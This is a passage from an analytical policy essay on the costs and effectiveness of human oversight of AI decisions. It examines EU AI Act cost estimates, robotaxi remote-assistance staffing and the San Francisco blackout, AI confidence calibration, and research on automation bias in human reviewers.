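The associations added that the costs would take 30–40% of a small firm's profits. This percentage predates the €600,000 figure. *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* (Mueller, 2021), published by the think tank Center for Data Innovation, put the cost for a business with a turnover of €10 million at up to €400,000, or about 40% of its profits. Axel Voss, a Member of the European Parliament, repeated the claim and gave the missing assumption, a profit margin of 10% (Voss, 2022). On those assumptions the firm makes a profit of €1 million, so €600,000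 would be 60% of its profits rather than 30–40%. The calculation also compares a cost that falls mostly in the first year with a single year's profit, although the firm would presumably sell its product for longer.

### €3.3 billion and €31 billion

DIGITALEUROPE's *The Executive Brief* (2025) lists among the burdens on European business an annual cost of €3.3 billion for complying with the AI Act if 10% of AI products are high-risk. It cites the 2021 study by Renda and colleagues, but in that study €3.3 billion is the highest estimate for the whole world in 2025. The study's estimate for the EU is €347–726 million, so a reader who takes €3.3 billion as the European cost will overestimate it by a factor of roughly five to ten.

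If oversight keeps its 27% share, it would cost the EU economy roughly €90–190 million a year. Certification would be an additional cost and could double the upper total. The share of systems that count as high-risk is also uncertain. Kilian and colleagues cite an assumption that 10–20% of European AI companies make such systems, and at 20% the study's estimates would double.

Mueller presented €31 billion as the Act's cost to the EU economy over five years. CEPS, the think tank that led the original study, concluded in its reply, *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), that he had probably multiplied the compliance cost, 17% of a system's value, by all AI investment. That would overstate the total, because most of the Act's requirements apply only to high-risk systems and many companies already do part of what they require.

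CEPS was defending its own work, but the arithmetic supports it. The study's highest estimates for 2021 to 2025 total €31.3 billion if every AI system in the EU is treated as high-risk and existing practice is not deducted. (The match is not exact, since Mueller's figure for 2025 alone is €10.9 billion and the study's is €11.4 billion.) If 10% of systems are covered and existing practice is deducted, the five-year total falls to €2.4 billion, of which oversight would be about €640 million.

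In 2026, five years after the rebuttal, Bonefeld-Dahl put the €31 billion figure in her headline but did not explain it in the text. She also warned that compliance costs could cut AI investment by 20%. Mueller had earlier projected a fall of "almost 20 percent", which he also derived from the study's cost figures rather than from what investors had done.

### The Commission's lower estimates

The Commission used the study for its impact assessment but did not adopt all of its numbers. The European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* puts the cost for each high-risk application at €6,000–7,000 once, plus €5,000–8,000 a year. When the Commission proposed the Act, it described the yearly sum as the cost of the time users would spend on human oversight. The yearly sum is therefore one of the few official figures that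 cover oversight and little else, and it is close to the study's €7,764.

Haataja and Bryson's *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (2021) warns readers to treat the study and the impact assessment as separate sources, because the Commission deliberately left out some costs. One of these was quality management, which Mueller counted. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff said that most companies making AI already had quality management systems and that counting them would be "misleading".

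Each side is right about some companies. A start-up that has never had a quality system should count it as a cost of the AI Act, but a medical-device maker that has run one for years should not. The omission still means that the associations were wrong to cite the Commission's impact assessment for the €319,000, since most of that sum is for quality management.

Recent estimates don't isolate the cost of oversight any better. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes to the European Commission an estimate of €23,850–40,400 per system for products already subject to safety and quality rules, but gives no breakdown. In its omnibus proposal, the Commission warned that missing standards and delays in setting up authorities could significantly raise compliance costs. That is a reason to finish the standards, and it would be one even if the Act didn't require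 human oversight.

Bauer Group's *Effort Assessment & Go/No-Go* is an unfinished guide from one company, so it is weak evidence of costs in general, but it offers a rare look at how a business might decide whether to offer a system in the EU. It estimates that a high-risk system the company can assess itself would take 268–536 hours of work at first (€32,000–64,000) and 104–208 hours a year afterwards (€12,000–25,000). The company would not offer a system in the EU if the system needed outside assessment, or if compliance cost more than 15% of what the product contributes to profit over three years.

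Under that rule, a product would have to contribute between €450,000 and €930,000 over three years to be worth selling, which is a real obstacle for small products. If oversight were 27% of the cost, as in the 2021 study, waiving it would lower the threshold to about €330,000–680,000. Some products would then become worth selling, but the waiver would not change the flat refusal of anything that needs outside assessment.

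Industry's accounts of abandoned projects also suggest that human oversight is not the main obstacle. Bonefeld-Dahl describes a manufacturer whose production kept shutting down at night because animals set off the safety light barriers. It developed an AI camera that could tell animals from people, but gave up after looking at the Act's requirements. The obstacles she lists include technical documentation, evidence about bias, security testing and monitoring after sale, but not human oversight. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) also omits human oversight from its summary of obligations that should go, which names registration, duplicate impact assessments, access to source code and CE marking (the EU's product-conformity label) for software.

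### Forty thousand jobs in Colorado

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Response to OSTP's Request for Information on Regulatory Reform for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a projection that Colorado's original AI law could reduce employment in the state by up to 40,000 jobs and economic output by nearly $7 billion. The projection comes from the Common Sense Institute, a research group that promotes free enterprise. The Chamber used it to argue that federal law should override state laws.

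The projection covers the whole law, which applied to eight areas, from education to legal services, and human review was only one part of it. The Chamber does not say how much of the projected job loss comes from human review, or how the Institute calculated job losses from the law's requirements. Any such calculation has to assume how much the law would reduce the use of AI and how many jobs would be lost as a result. Neither assumption is obvious, especially because companies often buy AI to save labour, and a duty to hear appeals would itself employ some people. "Up to" also means that 40,000 is the top of the range. The projection is close to useless as evidence on the cost of human oversight, though it might still be a fair warning about the law as a whole.

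The Chamber also says California's new privacy rules will cost businesses half a billion dollars. It attributes this to requirements such as notifying customers before using an algorithm and letting them opt out. If customers opt out, staff may have to handle their cases by hand, but the Chamber does not say how much of the cost would come from that work.

### Did earlier rules drive companies away?

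Forecasts like these would be more credible if earlier regulation had visibly reduced investment. The usual comparison is the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. The Commission's forecasts are little help because, according to Voss, its impact assessment included the savings from one law across Europe but did not calculate what businesses would spend to comply.

Renda and colleagues collected several surveys meant to fill the gap. In one survey of small businesses, 18% had spent more than €50,000. In another, by DataGrail, which sells privacy software, 74% of small and medium-sized firms had spent more than $100,000. Results this far apart probably depend more on who answered than on what the law cost, and they cannot show whether anyone invested less.

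*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared funding for young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. Relative to American companies, European ones closed about 18% fewer deals a week and raised about 40% less in the average deal. The comparison with the United States helps rule out worldwide swings in funding as the cause. But the study covers only the first few months, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave. If some investors moved their money from Europe to America, the gap would also overstate Europe's loss, because the same money would count as both a fall in Europe and a rise in America.

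*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. The exits don't show how many firms left, since one developer may have withdrawn several apps that hardly anyone used. The law's effect is also hard to separate from other changes in the store at the time, including Google's own removal of poor apps. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because nobody can tell beforehand which of them would have become popular.

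The two studies make the industry's general complaint hard to dismiss. Regulation can deter new products, and the 2021 study's cost tables would not include that effect, because companies have no compliance costs for products they never launch. Some of the companies that Renda and colleagues interviewed said they might avoid regulated AI altogether.

But the GDPR changed what companies could do with personal data, which many free apps depended on for income. The restriction on fully automated decisions was a small part of the law, and neither study estimates its effect separately. A lender could reasonably cite this research to argue for a simpler AI Act, but to argue for dropping human oversight, it would need evidence that products disappeared because someone had to supervise them.

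## Does the human work have to grow with use?

The argument for exemptions starts from the claim that human work grows with use. This is obviously true if loan officers read every application. But a bank can often decide how many applications its officers read, and that decision can change the cost more than years of growth would. A simple formula separates the two effects:

total cost = F + r × s × N

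F is the fixed cost of oversight, which includes the cost of designing the reviewers' software and studying monthly totals. N is the number of decisions, s is the share that a person reviews, and r is the cost of one review.

### What a lender would pay

A hypothetical lender makes 1,000,000 credit decisions a year. Each review takes six minutes, and a reviewer costs €60,000 a year for 1,500 working hours, or €40 an hour, so each review costs €4. Reviewing every decision would take 100,000 hours, the work of about 67 people, and cost €4 million a year.

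If people review only the riskiest 5% of decisions and a random 1% of the rest, there are 59,500 reviews, which about four people can handle for €238,000. The table compares these two policies with two others, assuming that the lender refuses 30% of applicants. It leaves out the fixed cost, which matters less as a lender grows.

| What people review | Reviews a year | Reviewers | Cost per decision |
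|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 1,000,000 | 67 | €4.00 |
| Every refusal | 300,000 | 20 | €1.20 |
| Appeals from one in twenty refused applicants, at an hour each | 15,000 | 10 | €0.60 |
| The riskiest 5% and a random 1% of the rest | 59,500 | 4 | €0.24 |

If the lender doubles in size, every reviewer count in the table doubles too, but the cost per decision stays the same. Human work therefore does grow with use when s is fixed, but that isn't enough to support the companies' argument. Businesses can grow even when many of their costs rise in proportion to sales. A lender that can afford €4 per decision at 100,000 decisions can afford it at a million, and a lender that can't afford it was already losing money at the smaller size. Growth itself would be the problem only if r or s rose with N.

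The law determines which rows of the table are available. Under a monitoring rule, such as Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, a lender can review a sample of decisions unless the provider's instructions require more. A sign-off rule sets s at 100% for the decisions it covers. Under an appeal rule, s depends on how many applicants appeal. Sampling does not apply under a presence rule.

A consumer lender in the EU will eventually face both a monitoring rule and an appeal rule. On these numbers, it would need about 14 people and pay €0.84 per decision, roughly a fifth of the cost of reviewing every decision. Companies also claim that no cheaper safeguard within the rule would be enough. Since the law allows this lender to use the cheaper review, the claim would have to mean that this review doesn't work well enough.

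### What a sample can miss

Reviewing a random sample might well not be enough. It is a good way to measure how often a system goes wrong. Suppose 1% of the lender's 950,000 lower-risk decisions are mistakes. The 9,500 sampled files would contain about 95 of them, enough to estimate the error rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. But the other 9,405 mistakes would go uncorrected, at least until someone used the sample to fix the system and went back over old cases.

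Rare mistakes are harder to spot. If 1,000 of these applicants have just returned from parental leave, the sample will include about ten of their files. If the system wrongly refuses three in ten of these applicants, the reviewers will see about three such refusals in a year, and different reviewers will probably handle them. The lender could sample extra files from parents, but only if it already suspected a problem.

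Reviewing the riskiest cases can still miss wrongful refusals. Credit software usually ranks applicants by their chance of default, which is a risk to the bank, while the risk to the applicant is being wrongly refused. If the software mistakes an applicant's parental leave for unemployment, it may give its prediction a high confidence score, and her file would then look like an easy case.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested how well 16 AI systems could pick out the cases that need a person, using 750 clinical audits. Most of the researchers were at the AI company Scale AI. In one type of audit, the system had to judge whether an intensive-care patient had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, based on the patient's records. It gave a verdict and stated its confidence as a percentage. Verdicts above a confidence threshold stood, and the rest went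 to a human reviewer.

READY, the name of their method, measures reliability, review burden and cost together. If c is the share of verdicts accepted without review, a the success rate among those, and h the reviewers' success rate on the others, then

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Chatrath and colleagues looked for the policy that needs the least human review to reach a chosen reliability. They set each system's threshold on half of the cases, froze it, and tested it on the other half. A system qualified only if they could conclude from the new cases, with 95% confidence, that the combined reliability was at least 76%. They assumed rather than measured that reviewers get 90% of cases right, so the results depend on how often real reviewers catch errors.

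Fifteen of the 16 systems qualified, but the share of cases they sent to a person ranged from 21% to 100%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted its mistakes. At the invented lender, those shares would require 26 and 20 reviewers, respectively, though this only gives a sense of scale because the shares come from clinical audits, not loans. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five confidence levels, so no threshold worked short of reviewing every case.

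So a company that finds human review too expensive may have bought the wrong software. The company can't necessarily tell this from accuracy scores, because accuracy across the 16 systems was almost unrelated to how well a system's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

Other results weaken the case for reviewing very few cases. Even in the half of cases where they were most confident, the best systems were wrong about 16% of the time. The share of cases needing review also rose steeply with the reliability target. To reach 85%, every system needed review of more than 90% of cases, partly because the reviewers were assumed to be only 90% reliable. The lender's 5% might therefore be reasonable for a model that makes one mistake in a hundred, but it would be reckless for these clinical audits.

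A low review rate can also look safe on old data but fail on new cases. GLM-5.2 seemed to need human review in only about a tenth of its cases, but it was the only system that did not qualify. Chatrath and colleagues calculate that a threshold cautious enough for it to qualify would have raised its review rate to 32%.

### Seventy assistants for three thousand cars

Robotaxis are a real example of human work at scale. When a driverless taxi meets something it can't interpret, such as an unusual road closure, it can request advice from a remote worker. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one assistant for every 43 vehicles. The number of vehicles on the road per assistant must be lower, since some are always parked or charging.

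The same fleet provided over 400,000 rides a week, so each ride took an average of less than two minutes of assistants' time, including the time they spend waiting. At the lender's rate of €40 an hour, that time would cost about €1.20 a ride. Waymo probably pays less, because about half of its assistants work in the Philippines. Keeping 70 assistants on duty day and night takes roughly 400 employees if each works 1,500 hours a year.

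These assistants respond to individual requests from the cars, usually within seconds, then return to a general pool to wait for the next one. They don't watch the cars continuously, and a car can reject their advice, so calling this supervision would overstate their role. In the formula, the car itself determines what goes into s, and no assistant checks its high-confidence decisions as it makes them.

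Early in 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven autonomous-vehicle companies about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), Waymo, Zoox and others replied. Waymo wrote that requests for help do "not grow in a 1-1 ratio" with miles driven, because better software has reduced requests per mile. It expects the improvement to continue and says its staffing will change accordingly.

Waymo would not publish its past or present operator-to-vehicle ratios, which it considers trade secrets. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. An outsider therefore can't calculate how the ratio has changed. Waymo has a commercial interest in appearing to need few people, so its statements about this are not ideal evidence. Still, it would be odd for the industry to claim that human work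 makes growth impossible while telling a different audience that it barely limits growth.

Chinese operators also expect to grow without hiring in proportion. In KrASIA's *Pony.ai CEO James Peng on the company's path in autonomous driving*, Peng says the ratio of staff to vehicles will not rise significantly even if the robotaxi company's fleet expands rapidly, but he gives no figure. If the ratio stayed level, twice as many cars would still require twice as many people, so he presumably expects it to fall. His colleague Wang Haojun said the remote-assistance ratio was one of the keys to large-scale driverless service, according to the investor news feed Longport. Pony.ai aimed to have more than 3,000 robotaxis by the end of 2026, about as many as Waymo had in February.

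Large fleets should need fewer assistants per car than small ones, even if the software never improves. Requests arrive unevenly, so a company needs some spare staff, but in a larger pool the fluctuations are smaller relative to the total work. A common rule of thumb from call centres is that if requests keep b people busy on average, about b + 2√b should be on duty. A fleet that keeps 7 assistants busy needs about 12 on duty, and one with ten times the work needs about 87, or roughly seven times as many.

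### When every car asks at once

This rule of thumb works only if cars need help at unrelated times. On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes "a concentrated spike" in these requests, which led to a backlog and added to congestion.

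Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, in a filing that some traffic lights had failed by noon but that its cars coped for several hours without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited at intersections for a reply. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

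Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops had ordinary causes such as traffic.

The city's account is more worrying. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent most of the time on hold. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes. A disabled Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. The city counted 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles, compared with six the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. Suspending service stops new trips, but someone still has to deal with the cars already in the road.

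At a later city hearing, Waymo blamed the surge in assistance requests for the slow hotline as well, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

The number of staff needed depends heavily on how many questions arrive at once. Suppose each of the 829 cars asks one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. If the questions are evenly spread, they keep about seven assistants busy. If they all arrive at once and the company wants to answer them within five minutes, it needs 83 assistants, about twelve times as many. With only seven on duty, the last car would wait about an hour.

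Requests may also take longer to resolve in a crisis. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to move particular cars first. An assistant who treats each car as a separate case can't easily do that. In the formula, r rises at the same time as s.

A company can prepare for such an evening by paying people to stand by, but this is expensive. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it instead monitors how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary. Human capacity limits the service in this case, but only at peaks. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, says a truck that gets no answer should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. A late reply then delays the truck but should not leave it in the way.

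Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests its cars send. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and should make them send fewer requests. Its system also alerts staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. Waymo explained that the confirmation checks dated from its early deployment and that it was refining them "to match our current scale".

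The industry's argument is most persuasive here. A human check that made sense for a small fleet caused trouble for a larger one, and Waymo had good reason to change it. But Waymo describes the checks as its own precaution, so their cost was not a compliance cost, and it could change them without an exemption. It also hasn't yet shown that its cars will handle a big blackout well with fewer confirmations. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he argued that regulators should now demand some proof that the company could cope with an earthquake.

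Remote staff would not have solved every such problem. At least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, and police blamed a system failure (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Passengers were stuck for hours (Wang, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, 2026). If a car can't move, advice from an office is of little use, and the company needs people on the street.

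### Should the law fix a ratio?

Markey's office found no US federal standards for remote assistance. The California Legislature's *SB 1246* analysis describes an earlier version of a state bill that would have required at least one remote assistant or driver for every three robotaxis.

At one person for every three cars, the 829 cars in the San Francisco blackout would have required 277 people on duty. If every car had asked a 30-second question at once, the staff could have answered them all in a minute and a half. During an ordinary hour in the example above, about 270 of the staff would have had nothing to do. At €40 an hour per person, this ratio costs about €13 per car per hour, compared with less than €1 at Waymo's ratio of one to 43.

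A ratio like this has the same drawback as a rule requiring a person in every cab, because better software doesn't reduce the number of staff a company needs. If the ratio had become law, robotaxi companies could have made a strong case that the human work had to grow with use and that no cheaper safeguard would satisfy the rule.

The bill would also have raised r, because it required remote assistants to be in the United States and hold a Californian driving licence. Waymo could not have used its assistants in the Philippines for cars in California. A later summary from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Advances*, applies the location requirement to remote drivers. Waymo says it has no remote drivers, so its overseas assistants seem unaffected by that version.

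Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, called the ratio arbitrary in its testimony, *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*. Waymo did not address a ratio in its filing on the blackout, but it resisted new rules more generally. It told the Public Utilities Commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's current rulemaking should address.

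The legislature seems to have dropped the ratio before the governor signed the bill, since Moon (2026) mentions no staffing ratio in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. The law Moon describes requires local technicians and US-based remote drivers, and penalises a company if its car blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes. It takes effect in July 2028.

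A penalty for blocking an ambulance is probably the better rule. A company can avoid it by hiring more assistants, improving its software or sending technicians faster, and it has a reason to find out which works best. But the penalty comes only after the ambulance is late. To cover this gap, San Francisco asked for emergency plans that companies test with city agencies and update as their fleets grow. Its proposal would make preparation grow with use without setting the number of control-room staff.

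### When checking costs more than deciding

Robotaxi companies expect to need less human help per mile as their software improves. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), gives a more pessimistic theory for the economy as a whole. In this theory, computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of having AI do a task. The cost of having a person verify the result falls much less, because people can only read and think so fast. Human checking then becomes scarce and limits how much AI output anyone can safely use.

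Catalini and colleagues think this explains why chat, images and short pieces of code caught on first. A person can check them in seconds. As AI agents take on longer tasks with higher stakes, checking takes longer, and more work will be cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.

If the lender's software costs €0.50 per decision and a person reviews each one for €4, review makes up 89% of the combined cost. If the software's cost falls to €0.01, review makes up more than 99%. A company could then truthfully say that human oversight accounts for nearly all of its costs, even though it spends the same amount on oversight and its total costs have fallen. A rising share is therefore poor evidence that oversight has become unaffordable.

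The theory does give companies a better reason to worry about r. People learn to judge difficult cases partly by doing easier ones, so if AI takes over the junior work, fewer people will become experts. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". A bank that automates its simple loans might find in ten years that experienced credit officers are scarce and expensive, partly because of its own automation.

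But the theory is a poor argument for exemptions. In the model, a company that skips verification keeps the savings while other people bear much of the risk, so it may want to deploy unchecked AI even when this is bad for society. The model therefore predicts that companies will sincerely complain that checking costs too much, whether or not the checking is worthwhile. Catalini and colleagues want governments to invest in better verification and make companies liable for serious harm, so that careful companies don't lose out to reckless ones.

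The paper is theoretical and does not measure how verification costs have changed. Waymo reports that requests for help per mile have fallen, which seems to conflict with the theory, at least for driving. The two may be compatible, because Waymo's assistants respond only when a car requests help, and a service can need less human help over time while most of its decisions go unchecked.

### Letting software do the checking

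A second AI system could save reviewers' time by checking all million of the first system's loan decisions and passing the doubtful ones to a person. But automated checkers are imperfect, and Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence because both systems may miss the same errors.

Suppose a checker costs €0.02 per decision and is good enough for the lender to halve its risk-based reviews, from 5% of decisions to 2.5%, while keeping the random 1%. The total cost, including the checker, falls from about €0.24 per decision to €0.16. If the lender then doubles to two million decisions, it needs about five reviewers instead of eight. Growth still adds human work, but the lender can double its volume by hiring only one more reviewer.

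The random sample matters more with a checker than without one. It is the only part of the review in which people regularly see decisions that neither system flagged, so the lender needs it to find out how many mistakes the checker misses. Cutting the random 1% would save less than €0.04 per decision, and the lender would not know whether its other savings were safe.

The AI Act allows this arrangement, since Article 14 does not require people to find every problem unaided. A checker could make their oversight more effective, though it could not replace the human overseers that Article 26 requires. The savings are smaller under a sign-off rule. A delivery platform could shorten each review by having a checker gather the evidence on a courier, but a person would still have to decide every account closure.

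## Does the human reviewer prevent harm?

Paying people to review AI decisions makes sense only if the reviews prevent enough harm. A simple break-even rule is that review pays when

p × c × H > r

Here p is the system's error rate, H is the average harm per error, r is the cost of one review (€4 for the hypothetical lender), and c is the share of errors that reviewers correct, after subtracting the errors they add. If the system gets 2% of decisions wrong and c is 40%, the average error must do more than €500 of harm for review to be worthwhile.

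Suppose the woman who was refused an €8,000 loan borrows the money elsewhere for three years, at 12% interest instead of 6%. The mistake costs her about €800. If that loss is typical, review passes the test when c is 40% but fails when c is 5%, because the threshold then rises to €4,000.

Reviewers can catch plenty of errors and still have a low c. In 1,000 decisions, the system makes 20 errors and gets 980 right. The reviewer in this table always catches 12 of the 20:

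| Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | c | Harm per error at which review pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 40% | Over €500 |
| 12 | 11 | 5% | Over €4,000 |
| 12 | 13 | −5% | Never |

The good reviewer and the harmful one differ by nine bad changes in 980 correct decisions, or less than 1%. This makes accurate systems hard to review, because there is so much to spoil. (The table treats all errors as equally harmful. In lending, a wrongful refusal hurts the applicant, while a loan approved by mistake mostly hurts the bank.)

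### The case against oversight mandates

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stress human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. Green concludes that most research shows people can't reliably do the checking that any of the three approaches requires.

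In some of Green's examples, people trust the system too much. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces this automation bias but does not eliminate it. Other examples involve bad overrides. American judges often rejected an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green also cites an old problem in automation research, which is that organisations adopt a system because it outperforms people in some respect, then ask the same people to check it.

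If human review doesn't work, requiring it can do more harm than good. Officials may approve a faulty system on the grounds that a reviewer will catch its mistakes, then blame the reviewer when the system causes harm. After Detroit police arrested a Black man based on a wrong facial-recognition match, the technology companies blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

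Green also cites evidence that human reviewers can catch errors. In an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff overrode many of the tool's mistakes. His criticism is also narrower than his paper's title suggests, because he uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment of a particular decision. It applies most directly to sign-off rules, and much less to an analyst who studies a bank's refusals every month.

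### What experiments found before 2025

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a loan officer would.

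Combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. But they did worse than the better of the two working alone, person or AI, by 0.23 overall and by 0.27 in decision tasks.

The average hides a large split. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this, and their results can be converted into c:

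| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 63% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | −15% |

The AI was equally accurate at identifying birds and spotting fake reviews. People who were better than the AI at identifying birds removed most of its errors, but people who were bad at spotting fake reviews added more. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

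This weakens the case for overseeing good systems, though perhaps less than it seems to. A credit officer may predict defaults less accurately than software does and still recognise a case of parental leave. If she changed the software's decisions only in such cases, she would have a positive c despite being less accurate overall.

Experiments on automation bias show that wrong advice can strongly affect even experts. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating in 79.7% of cases when the suggestion was right but 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and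 45.5%.

The experienced group rejected nearly half of the bad suggestions and gave the right rating, but they also gave the wrong rating in about 18% of the 28 cases with good suggestions. The corrections and the added mistakes nearly cancel out, leaving a c of about 4%. For the inexperienced group, c is about −28%. These values shouldn't be applied to real clinics, because an AI that is wrong in 30% of cases is unrealistic and a wrong rating is not necessarily a missed cancer. But they show that a doctor who catches 45% of the AI's errors may barely reduce the total number of errors.

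Better AI can also make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI examined CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. If this happens with loans, c may fall as the software improves.

### What newer studies found

The older experiments mostly tested traditional software, not generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, nearly all of them new. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. As before, people with AI outperformed people alone, this time by 0.53. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two working alone, by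 0.35.

Combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of a task than when both did all of it. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the credit officer could be more useful if she checked whether the software has correctly interpreted an applicant's employment history and left the prediction of default to the software.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first by themselves and then with AI advice. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, they changed their minds about whether the share was above 25%. The change corrected an error 29 times and introduced one 38 times. Researchers often recommend having reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the AI's, but doing so did not fully protect these experts. Under time pressure, they did not follow wrong advice more often, but when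 they did follow it, their estimates were further off.

Too much distrust can be just as damaging. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Participants switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. Both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. Training reviewers to be more sceptical could therefore lower c.

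The best evidence for human reviewers comes from studies of experts doing their normal jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. All four of the latter tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Several of the nine used online crowdworkers, who had no stake in the answers and earned more by working faster. The survey suggests that much of the reported bias may come from people having no reason to check properly.

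Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways oversight can work, each harder than the last. A person can take over from the AI, detect its errors, or achieve synergy, which means reducing the AI's risks without adding new ones. The break-even rule requires something close to synergy, since c counts the reviewer's own mistakes. The newer studies don't rule out synergy, but a company can't assume that hiring a qualified person will achieve it.

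### 1.2 seconds per claim

Health insurance in the United States provides evidence from outside the laboratory. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, used a system called PxDx for these reviews. The software checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list approved for each test or procedure. If it wasn't, the software sent the claim to a doctor for denial.

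Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000. A former Cigna doctor said that denying fifty claims took ten seconds, and former employees said the doctors did not see the patients' records. If so, the doctors could not have noticed when the software was wrong, and their c would have been close to zero.

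Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. The company said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and that, because the review happens after treatment, nobody loses care.

One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, a physician named Nick van Terheyden, appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no documented history of the deficiency the test was meant to detect. An independent reviewer then read his medical record and reversed the decision seven months after the test. All three doctors were human reviewers, but only the last was independent of Cigna and clearly willing to disagree with it.

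Alan Muney, the former executive who developed PxDx, objected to individual review because of its cost, saying it would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more doctors. He is probably right about the staffing. Four minutes for each of the 300,000 claims would take 20,000 hours, or about 80 full-time doctors for two months. Cigna's internal performance spreadsheet went to just over 70 doctors at the time.

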